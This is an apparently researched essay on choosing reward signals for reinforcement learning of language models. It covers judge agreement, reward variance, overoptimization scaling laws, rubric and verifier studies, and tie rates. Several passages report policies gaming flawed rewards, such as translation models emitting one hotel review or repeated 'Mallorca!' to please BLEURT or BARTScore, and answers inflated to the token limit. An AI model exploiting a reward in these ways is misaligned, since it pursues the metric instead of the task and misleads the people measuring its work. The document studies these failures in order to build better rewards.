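When a signal and the judge disagree, the agreement rate can't show which one is wrong. Finding out requires labels from a more reliable source on some of the same pairs. Tests or known answers can often supply these labels for code and mathematics, but for open-ended writing they usually have to come from people. Another language model is a poor substitute because models often make the same mistakes.

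The labelled subset should be a random sample that includes pairs on which the signal and the judge agree. Labelling only the disagreements shows which of the two is right more often, but it misses the errors they share, which are all among the agreements. With a random sample, a researcher can fill in the four counts from the example above: both right, only the judge right, only the signal right and both wrong.

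The most useful number is the share of the judge's errors that the signal gets right. If the two make independent errors, this share is about the same as the signal's overall accuracy. A much lower share means that the signal mostly repeats the judge's mistakes. In the example, the share is 70% for the independent signal and 20% for the redundant one. A judge that is right on 75% of 400 labelled pairs makes about 100 errors, which gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, easily small enough to tell those two signals apart. A judge that is right on 95% makes only about 20 errors, which widens the margin to closer to 20 points, but a second signal would also have far less to correct.

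Human labels are imperfect too. Awuni and colleagues had three researchers label 400 pairs of responses without knowing which models had written them. They excluded one researcher for failing quality criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on only 266 pairs. Using only the agreed pairs makes the labels more reliable, but it probably leaves out many of the close ones, where a second signal could help most. A team can recover some disputed pairs by asking more people to label them, and it should report how many remain unresolved.

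## Why agreement on fixed pairs can fail once training starts

A signal can agree with an accurate judge on nearly every stored pair and still make a poor reward. The agreement rate doesn't measure how far apart a signal's scores are, but training uses those gaps. The stored pairs contain only outputs from the starting policy, and training changes what the policy writes. The agreement rate also weights every pair equally, although mistakes about the best outputs do more damage than mistakes about the worst. A team may also convert the score after testing it, so the reward used in training differs from the score that was tested.

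### Order without spacing

Suppose two signals both rank four answers to a prompt in the order A, B, C, D. The first scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the second scores them 10, 3, 2 and 1. Any judge would agree with both signals equally often. But training compares each score with an average. B's score of 3 is above the first signal's average of 2.5, so training on that signal makes B more likely, but it is below the second signal's average of 4, so training on that one makes B less likely.

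Razin and colleagues studied a related problem, in which a signal ranks outputs correctly but scores them so similarly that training barely moves. They define a reward's accuracy on a prompt x as the share of output pairs for which

sign(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) = sign(r_G(x, y) − r_G(x, y′))

where r is the training reward and r_G is true quality. This is the agreement rate with a perfect judge. They define reward variance as the variance of r over the policy's own outputs to the prompt, which equals

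½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

for two independent samples y and y′. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, and reward variance only on its size. Shrinking every gap to a tenth leaves accuracy unchanged but cuts the variance to a hundredth.

Their first theorem links variance to speed. Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

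C · V^(−1/3)

where C depends on the size of the improvement, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the maximum output length and the network itself. If V is a thousand times smaller, the bound is ten times higher. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the training reward. It is only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress.

The proof starts from the update rule, in which each output's advantage multiplies its gradient term. If all the likely outputs earn nearly the same reward, their advantages are close to zero, and so is the average update. Razin and colleagues proved that the higher derivatives of the training objective also shrink when the reward variance is low, so the small gradient can't grow quickly and the policy stays near its starting point for a long time.

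For their second theorem, they constructed two rewards for the same starting policy. One ranks every output correctly but squeezes all the scores into a tiny range, so true quality can take arbitrarily long to improve. The other gives a score of 1 to a single good output and scores near zero, in the wrong order, to everything else. With 1,000 possible outputs, this reward would rank at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. Yet it improves the policy in a time proportional to 1/π, where π is the starting probability of the good output. That is fast if the policy already writes the good output one time in ten, but very slow if it does so one time in a million.

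These extreme cases don't show that inaccurate rewards are good. Razin and colleagues proved that at almost any level of accuracy, some rewards train a policy quickly and others slowly. They also proved that which of two rewards is better can depend on the policy. For example, a reward that singles out one good output has high variance for a policy that often produces that output and almost none for a policy that rarely does.

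All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates each gradient from a few samples. The second and third also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible output. Unlike a language model, such a policy can't generalise from one answer to a similar one.

### How much variance mattered in experiments

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on the five reward models described earlier, each trained on a different mixture of pairs. They added a sixth reward by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which keeps every ranking correct but removes nearly all the spread on those prompts. They trained with RLOO, an algorithm that compares the rewards of outputs for the same prompt, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by their standard deviation.

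The researchers first rescaled each reward to have the same overall spread across all prompts and outputs, so its reward variance is roughly the share of its variation that lies between outputs for the same prompt. This share was 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained models, 0.26 for the true reward and 0.11 for the altered version.

The altered reward had perfect accuracy but raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. One trained reward model improved true quality faster than the true reward did for the first couple of epochs. With longer training, the gains from the trained models levelled off sooner than those from the true reward and sometimes reversed.

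The table gives correlations across the six rewards after one epoch of training. "Accuracy" covers pairs from the policy and from an existing dataset, and the last column averages accuracy with reward variance.

| Starting policy | Variance and gain in training reward | Variance and gain in true quality | Accuracy and gain in true quality | Both combined and gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
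| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.40 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different measure of true quality | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.66 | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.29 |

Variance predicted how fast the training reward would rise much more reliably than it predicted true quality. The combined measure did best in every row, though only barely in the last, where the trained models' variances were all similar. Six rewards are too few for precise correlations. The altered reward also affects the correlations strongly because it has perfect accuracy but the lowest variance, which makes accuracy look like a worse predictor.

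A second set of experiments shows the danger of choosing a reward model by variance alone. Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train six policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in training reward for all six. It also had the lowest accuracy on each policy's own outputs, and it never produced the largest gain in true quality. The best reward model for true quality varied by policy.

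The spacing between scores matters less when a reward only has to choose among finished outputs. If a developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a reward that ranks them all correctly always picks the best one, however close the scores are.

### What GRPO's normalisation changes

Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, multiplying every score by a constant has no effect on the advantages. Scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 give advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Scores of 0.503, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.497 give the same advantages. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the division as an adaptive step size, because it lengthens the step on prompts where the variance is low. The reward that Razin and colleagues multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts should therefore lose most of its disadvantage under GRPO.

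Spacing still matters after normalisation. Answer B in the first example has a positive advantage under one signal and a negative one under the other. Very small gaps are also more likely to be noise. If each score includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, real differences account for 95% of the expected variance in the first group above, but only 0.2% in the second. GRPO scales both groups' advantages to the same size, so the update from the second group is almost entirely noise.

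An agreement test can miss this if the two outputs in each pair have very different true scores. With the same random error, the signal would almost always rank two outputs correctly if their true scores differed by 0.3, as those of a coherent greedy answer and a garbled sample might. If two good samples differed by 0.002, it would rank them correctly only about 51% of the time.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports an experiment in which removing the division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the variety of the outputs when the reward came from a noisy reward model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free.

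The division can also magnify a signal that a team has given a small weight. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that received a small extra reward based on their own predictions. In groups where every attempt had failed, only the extra reward differed between attempts, so GRPO turned its tiny differences into full-sized advantages. Varying its weight over a tenfold range did not consistently change the advantages, and training collapsed at every setting. A team that adds a grammar score to a pass-or-fail reward could have the same problem on prompts where every output fails.

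Low reward variance also causes trouble when training includes regularisation, the terms that keep a policy close to its starting point or keep its outputs varied. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted training prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured how much the reward and regularisation each contributed to the updates. The reward's contribution grew with the variance, while regularisation's was the same size in every group. Regularisation therefore dominated on low-variance prompts, and it pushes the model in much the same way whatever the prompt is. The researchers found that models could drift into reasoning that looked varied but hardly depended on the question. Training only on the prompts with the highest variance reduced this problem and improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code.

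Exact ties leave no gap to magnify, and the next section reports how often they occur in training.

### The policy leaves the stored outputs behind

Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including ones that were too rare at the start to appear in the stored pairs. If a signal overrates some of these rare outputs, the policy will gradually produce them more often.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more quality judgements than people could supply, so their standard of true quality was the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. When they trained a policy against each proxy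 with PPO, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of log(π_new / π_old), the log of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold reward followed the formula

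R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain over the starting policy and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain has disappeared by the time d is e (about 2.7) times as large. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold reward peaks at a distance of 4.5 and is back at its starting level at 12.2.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher, but one value of α fitted proxies of every size. The formula therefore gives the same gain for all of them at d = 1, where log d is zero. Good and poor proxies produced similar improvements early in training, and the improvements differed only later. A short training run can miss this difference, and an agreement test on the starting policy's outputs may miss it too.

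Gao and colleagues discussed four ways in which a proxy can mislead, and they used two of them to explain the shape of these curves. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed, choosing outputs with higher proxy scores still raises expected quality. Each point of proxy reward is simply worth less, by the factor

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

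Noise of this kind slows progress but can't reverse it. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the fall in gold reward to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data, where patterns from that data no longer held. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. It could then score 100% on an agreement test with answers of 60 to 150 tokens, even though training will later produce answers of 600 tokens, where extra length may no longer help.

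The study used GPT-3 models, so its fitted constants are a poor guide to current models. Its gold reward was also only a model of human preferences, so the study couldn't measure that model's errors. Using a larger policy or penalizing drift may not be a simple fix. A policy five times larger reached its peak at almost the same distance, and a penalty on drift affected the gold reward much as stopping training early did.

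### A translation metric that failed as an objective

BLEURT is a neural network that scores a translation by comparing it with a reference translation. Neural metrics like it match human ratings better than older word-overlap measures such as BLEU. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested such metrics as training objectives.

Small translation models were first trained on human translations, then trained further with one metric at a time. In the second stage, each model produced 12 candidate translations of a sentence, and training shifted probability towards those the metric scored highest. The table shows how the scores for English–German translation had changed by the time the training metric reached its highest value. A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative.

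| Metric used for training | Change in its own score | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −574% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | +13% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |

The model trained on BLEURT had largely stopped translating. It produced the same German hotel review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a nearly identical one for another 386, and together they made up more than a third of the output. BLEURT gave the review high scores regardless of the reference: 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was a sentence wishing the reader sunshine.

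Yan and colleagues traced the review to the translation data, which contained many similar reviews. That data made such sentences easy for the model to produce, and the researchers suggest it may also have led BLEURT to overrate them. BARTScore instead rewarded endless repetition. In German–English translation, the most common output was "Mallorca!" repeated over and over.

Ordinary translations would almost never pair an unrelated sentence with a hotel review, so BLEURT could rank a large set of stored pairs well without revealing this fault. The result also depended on the language direction. When the models translated into English, training on BLEURT was stable and also raised COMET. COMET was a much more robust training objective than BLEURT, although it still lowered BLEU.

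The researchers reduced the problem by combining metrics or by keeping the ordinary word-by-word training loss alongside the metric. Their models were small by current standards, and a large language model may learn less obvious ways to exploit a metric, such as the adversarial outputs that policies have learned when trained with reasoning judges.

### Errors among the best outputs

As training proceeds, more and more of the policy's outputs come from the top of the signal's range. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out what this means for reward errors. If λ is the weight of the penalty on drifting from the starting policy π₀, the policy that best balances reward and penalty is

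π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ)

The exponential heavily favours high scores. With λ = 0.1, it multiplies the starting probability of an output that scores 0.9 by a factor e⁴ (about 55) times as large as the factor for one that scores 0.5.

To compare different errors, they measured true quality as a percentile among the starting policy's outputs, so the starting average is 0.5. They also assumed that the signal only reorders outputs and leaves the overall distribution of scores unchanged. If g(u) is the true percentile of an output that the signal places at percentile u, the average quality after training is

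∫₀¹ g(u) e^(u/λ) du / (λ(e^(1/λ) − 1))

The amount of drift doesn't depend on g, so two signals can make different mistakes while moving the policy equally far.

The table applies this formula to two faulty signals. One ranks the worse half of the outputs in reverse order, and the other ranks the better half in reverse. Both still place every output in the correct half. The numbers are new calculations, not results from the paper.

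| | Correct signal | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with true quality on random pairs** | **100%** | **75%** | **75%** |
| Quality after training, λ = 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Quality after training, λ = 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Quality after training, λ = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Quality after training, λ = 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The two faulty signals have the same agreement rate because each misorders a quarter of all pairs. With a strong penalty, they also give similar results. As the penalty weakens and the policy moves further, the signal with errors among the worse outputs works almost as well as the correct one. With the signal that has errors among the better outputs, quality rises to 0.63 and then falls back almost to where it started.

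Zhang and colleagues tested the idea using rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for judging an answer. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, a smaller model checked which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. GPT-4.1 then refined the rubrics by comparing either pairs of good answers or pairs of excellent ones. Each set of rubrics supplied the reward for training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO.

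The table gives the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences on pairs of answers. In each pair, the weaker answer came from the starting policy and the stronger one from Qwen3-8B, a more capable version of the same model. The last column gives the trained policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B on general prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Rubrics | Agreement on weaker answers | Agreement on stronger answers | Win rate after training |
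|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 66.2% | 40.3% | 31.3% |
| Refined with one good pair | 67.9% | 42.2% | 33.5% |
| Refined with one excellent pair | 66.7% | 45.8% | 36.8% |
| Refined with four excellent pairs | 68.9% | 49.2% | 38.7% |
| Refined with four excellent, varied pairs | 69.8% | 47.9% | 39.7% |

The second and third rows are the most relevant to signal selection. On the starting policy's own outputs, the rubrics refined with a good pair had 1.2 points higher agreement than those refined with an excellent pair. That lead is well within the margin of error for 1,000 prompts, so pairs of these weaker answers probably couldn't separate the two sets of rubrics. The rubrics refined with an excellent pair had higher agreement on stronger answers and produced the better policy. Agreement on stronger answers didn't always predict which policy would be better, though, since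 the last two rows are in the opposite order.

The study counted ties as wrong, so an agreement rate of 40.3% doesn't mean the original rubrics were worse than guessing. Two strong answers can easily meet all the same criteria and tie. Ties are still a problem for training, because a policy that has learned to meet every criterion can't raise its rubric score any further.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so some of the gain may reflect its own preferences. Scores also rose on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by experts, from 0.300 with the original rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones. In longer training runs on health and finance prompts, the policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer.

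ALaRM tested factuality's agreement with the holistic judge on all pairs, but used factuality only for outputs in roughly the top 30% by holistic reward. If the scores of the two outputs in a pair were independent, both would pass that threshold in about 9% of pairs. Suppose factuality agreed with the judge on 50% of those pairs and 72% of the rest. Its overall agreement would be 70%, even though it was no better than chance at comparing two outputs that both received the factuality reward. Lai and colleagues don't report agreement separately for pairs above the threshold, so their results can't rule this out.

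### When the reward differs from the score in the test

ALaRM tested factuality as the share of correct sentences, but in training its sigmoid gave a reward of about 0.62 for each correct sentence and about 0.38 for each false one. The examples in the table are calculated from the published settings, not taken from answers in the study.

| Answer | Factuality rate used in the test | Factuality reward paid in training |
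|---|---|---|
| Three correct sentences | 100% | 1.87 |
| Three correct and two false | 60% | 2.62 |
| Five false sentences | 0% | 1.89 |

The first answer would beat either of the others in the test, but the factuality part of the reward ranks it last. Even an answer of five false sentences scores slightly higher than one of three correct sentences. A signal could therefore agree with the judge on every test pair and still train the policy to give worse answers.

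The holistic reward limits this effect. It had a weight of 5 in question answering, so a drop of 0.15 standard deviations in the holistic reward would cancel the 0.75 gained from two false sentences. The total reward would fall if adding them lowered UltraRM's score by more than that or pushed the answer below the threshold.

The lengths of the trained models' answers don't show whether this incentive had any effect, because no run changed only the sigmoid. Answers averaged 87.8 tokens with the holistic reward alone, 97.6 with ALaRM, 98.5 with the weighted sum and 116.8 with factuality alone. ALaRM's answers were longer than the holistic-only model's, which is consistent with the incentive. But the longest answers came from the factuality-only model, which didn't use the sigmoid. Its raw scores of 0.5 and −0.5 also favour longer answers whenever more than half of the added sentences are correct.

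The translation results are another reason for caution. Each correct token earned 0.5 from the grammar signal, so ten more correct tokens added 5 points, or about 1.7 standard deviations of the holistic reward at its weight of 3. This incentive to write more was much stronger than in question answering, yet ALaRM's translations averaged 37.0 tokens, compared with 36.7 for the model trained on the holistic reward alone.

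## What happened when signals were used for training

The most direct evidence about agreement comes from studies that measured it for several signals and then trained a policy on each. Researchers first did this with general reward models, and the results were mixed. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that accuracy predicted the outcome of training fairly well, but Frick and colleagues that year and *RewardBench 2* in 2025 found that the highest-scoring reward models often didn't produce the best policies.

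More recent studies have tested cheaper or narrower signals. Most of them measure agreement on individual criteria or on the scores of individual outputs, rather than on which of two outputs is better. A signal can do well on either measure and still rank outputs poorly. For example, a judge can be right about 90% of criteria and still often misrank two similar answers, because their order depends on the few criteria on which they differ.

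### Text overlap as a reward

The most favourable result involves BLEU, a word-overlap score from 2002 that many researchers consider too crude for open-ended writing. BLEU compares an output with one or more reference answers:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also appear in a reference. BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the output is longer than the closest reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. An 80-word output with a 100-word reference would lose 22% of its score.

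Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, measured agreement with human judgments on pairs of answers. They used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with two models' answers and a user's preference between them, and had language models write the reference answers.

| Signal | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Prefer the longer answer | 65.1% |
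| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives the larger reward model's rate as 75.6% instead of 77.6%. The lower figure would put the larger model behind the smaller one, but BLEU is within about 3.5 points of the larger model with either figure. Each rate has a margin of error of about 3 points.

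The researchers then trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, with either BLEU or the 8-billion-parameter reward model as the reward. They also trained the two Qwen models on random rewards, which agree with any judge half the time on average. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
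| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised training on the references | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU and the reward model had similar agreement rates and produced similar gains, while random rewards produced little or none. In a small human evaluation, two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the other model's in 67.5% of pairs, and the other rater did so in 52.5%.

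The last row of the table shows supervised training, which teaches a model to reproduce the reference answers directly. With the same number of training steps, it did about as well as training with BLEU on two models and better on the third. Much of BLEU's benefit may therefore come from having good reference answers.

The BLEU reward used in training also differed from the one with 74.2% agreement. The training reward used a single reference per prompt from the Tulu 3 training dataset, and people had written nearly half of those references.

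Smaller differences in agreement predicted training results poorly. Combining BLEU with the reward model gave higher agreement than either signal alone. But in a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.9 when trained with the combination, compared with 45.3 for BLEU and 44.1 for the reward model. These gaps are too small to rank the three, especially since the reward model beat BLEU with 5,000 prompts.

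Chang and colleagues also trained with references from five language models, one at a time. Across the five sources, the correlation between agreement with people and the trained model's score was 0.34. They call this moderately strong, but with five data points the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.9. With Gemini's references, agreement was 69.5%, higher than the length rule's, yet the trained model averaged 34.6, almost exactly its score before training. One likely reason is that Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens while training capped outputs at 512, so the policy could not avoid the brevity penalty.

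The choice of prompts mattered as much as the choice of signal. With BLEU as the reward, training on 1,000 prompts where the untrained model scored poorly raised the average to 45.3, while training on 1,000 prompts where it already scored well left the average at 33.4. The signal's agreement rate alone can't predict that difference.

### Metrics built from a few ratings

AutoMetrics, the system that Ryan and colleagues built around their bank of 48 metrics, can also write new metrics for a task. A language model proposes criteria, a judge scores outputs on each one, and a regression weights the criteria that best predict the available ratings. The study measured agreement per score, as Kendall's rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

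To test whether such a metric could guide optimisation, the researchers used 50 airline customer-service tasks from Tau-Bench, a benchmark with a known correct outcome for each task. They ran an agent eight times on each of 25 tasks and gave AutoMetrics the true results. It produced five metrics and dropped two because they correlated negatively with success. The optimiser GEPA then rewrote the agent's prompt to raise the combined score of the remaining three. This wasn't reinforcement learning, since the model's weights never changed.

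On the other 25 tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 60% to 72%, give or take 6 points. Optimising on the true reward gave 68%, give or take 11. The 12-point gain is three tasks out of 25, and the 4-point lead over the true reward is one task. We can reasonably conclude that the metrics were a usable substitute for the true reward here, but not that they were better.

The conditions were also favourable. The metrics were learned from the true outcome, whereas most teams would have only subjective ratings. Prompt optimisation gives a policy less room to exploit a faulty metric than thousands of weight updates would.

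Ryan and colleagues warn that metrics built this way can pick up "dataset artifacts rather than system quality". The 200 runs came from only 25 tasks, so a criterion could predict success by tracking which tasks were easy. The same problem can occur when scores are pooled across prompts.

### Twelve verifiers on medical questions

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, compared a wider range of signals. Their main experiments used HealthBench's medical questions and rubrics. A language model, the verifier, checks which rubric criteria an answer meets. The reward is again the weighted share of criteria met, except that criteria describing faults count against the answer.

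The researchers measured the verifier's agreement, criterion by criterion, with three stronger models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The table reports agreement as F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of criteria the verifier marked as met that the stronger model also marked as met. Recall (R) is the share of criteria the stronger model marked as met that the verifier also marked as met. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only when both are high.

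They then trained Qwen3 models with GRPO for about 100 steps on each verifier's rewards. The same three strong models scored the trained models on separate questions.

| Verifier | F1 | Trained 8B model | Trained 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 120B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
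| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | not available |
| Ministral 14B | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 4 Small | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| No training | | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Across the twelve verifiers, the rank correlation between F1 and the 8B model's score is only 0.31. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had the same F1, but the score was 0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and collapsed to 0.11 with Qwen3 8B. The collapse also occurred with the 4B and 1.7B models. Plesner and colleagues couldn't explain it, although Qwen3 8B had failed to give a verdict on about 8% of criteria in their screening test.

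Training with Grok 4.20 as the verifier produced the best 8B model, although its F1 was only the eighth highest. That F1 is less certain than the others because Grok's agreement figures for the full set of questions are identical to its figures for the hard questions alone. The same is true of Mistral 4 Small but of no other verifier, so the paper may have used the hard-question figures twice for these two.

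Agreement with the holistic judge predicted training results better for the smallest model, with a rank correlation of 0.58 over eleven verifiers. Training with the weak verifier LFM2 24B left the 8B model about where it started but ruined the 1.7B model, whose answers shrank from about 800 tokens to one.

The researchers also tested simple rules for choosing a verifier, averaging the 8B model's results over medical, financial and legal questions. Choosing the verifier with the highest Spearman correlation with the strong models gave 85% of the improvement that the best verifier gave, and choosing the cheapest gave 82%. Ranking these candidates by agreement therefore gained very little over ranking them by price. This doesn't show that agreement is worthless, because the cheapest verifier was usually GPT oss 20B, which has fairly high agreement itself.

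An appendix estimates how much of the variation in scores can be explained by agreement. After accounting for the trained model, the type of question and the evaluator, the identity of the verifier that supplied the reward explained a further 25.5% of the variation. The verifier's accuracy alone explained 16.5%, about two-thirds as much. That analysis left out the Qwen3 8B verifier. A second analysis included it but covered only the 8B trained model. In that analysis, the verifier's identity explained 43.4% of the variation and the best measure of agreement explained only 4.3%. Agreement can therefore look like a fairly good or a very poor predictor of scores, depending on whether the analysis includes the Qwen3 8B verifier, whose failure is unexplained.

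Some of the mismatch arises because accuracy counts correctly judged criteria instead of comparing answers. Suppose a verifier checks eight answers against ten equally weighted criteria and wrongly marks the same criterion as met for all eight. Its accuracy is 90%, but every reward is too high by the same amount, so the error cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average. A second verifier also makes one error per answer and is also 90% accurate, but its errors fall on different criteria and raise some rewards and lower others, which can change which answers training reinforces.

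Measurement error explains some of the rest. The F1 scores came from at most 40 questions with about 450 criteria. Even if those criteria were independent, an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of almost 4 points, so the order of the top four verifiers is uncertain. The study also had no controlled repeats of its training runs, so chance could account for many of the smaller differences between trained models.

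On financial questions, scores after training varied even less with the verifier's F1. The 8B models trained with six verifiers, whose F1 scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.80, all scored 0.45 or 0.46, up from 0.23 before training. The model trained with GPT oss 120B as the verifier reached only 0.38, although that verifier's F1 was 0.76. By the end of that run, 96% of the model's answers hit the 5,000-token limit, up from 9% at the start. The verifier's agreement on earlier, shorter answers did not predict this increase.

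### Judge accuracy and tied rewards

Changing how a judge reports its verdicts can affect training even when the judge stays the same. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with two small judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, on medical and scientific questions. They measured the judges' accuracy on each criterion against three stronger models, trained two small policies with GRPO, and had GPT-OSS-120B, one of those three stronger models, score the results.

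One experiment replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings gave the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, which a coin toss would match or beat about 23% of the time. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings won seven of eight, yet its measured accuracy was lower with ratings in all four of its settings. The two accuracies aren't fully comparable, because a rating that is one point off still earns 90% credit, while a wrong true-or-false verdict earns none. Even so, a team that chose the format by accuracy would probably have chosen the less useful one.

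Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings help because they produce fewer ties. Five equally weighted true-or-false criteria allow only six different rewards, while ratings allow 51. The paper defines the reward tie rate as the share of output pairs within a GRPO group that receive identical rewards, averaged over groups. If six of eight outputs score 0.8 and the other two score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, a rate of 53.6%. Zhang and colleagues also count uniform groups, from which the model learns nothing because every output gets the same reward.

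With true-or-false verdicts on one criterion at a time, 26% to 38% of pairs were tied and 3% to 8% of groups were uniform. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings. But the study's other experiments show that more ties don't always mean worse training. The table gives three examples, each with test scores from two benchmarks.

| Change to the judge's instructions | Tied pairs | Uniform groups | Test scores |
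|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B judges all criteria at once instead of separately | 26.3% → 63.6% | 2.6% → 33.8% | 0.558 → 0.547 and 0.516 → 0.494 |
| GPT-OSS-20B gives no explanation instead of explaining first | 34.8% → 69.4% | 6.2% → 38.8% | 0.261 → 0.262 and 0.321 → 0.323 |
| Qwen2.5-3B explains after its verdict instead of before | 36.3% → 43.7% | 7.3% → 12.6% | 0.140 → 0.153 and 0.266 → 0.275 |

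In the second row, the model learned nothing from more than a third of the groups, but its scores didn't fall. In the third row, ties became more common and the scores rose. Tie rates alone are a poor basis for ranking judges, though these rates come from one run per setting and may be somewhat unusual.

In the other two experiments, higher accuracy did go with better policies on average. Judging all the criteria at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced the worse policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. Giving the verdict before the explanation was the most accurate option in five of eight settings and produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 comparisons.

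### Similar agreement, opposite results

The strongest evidence against relying on agreement comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three small policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

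The researchers measured agreement for each score using Krippendorff's alpha, which penalises large differences more than small ones. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge supplying the reward | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a written rubric | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
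| 4B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 85.1 | failed to stay high |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | kept rising to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | failed to stay high |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | kept rising to a high level |

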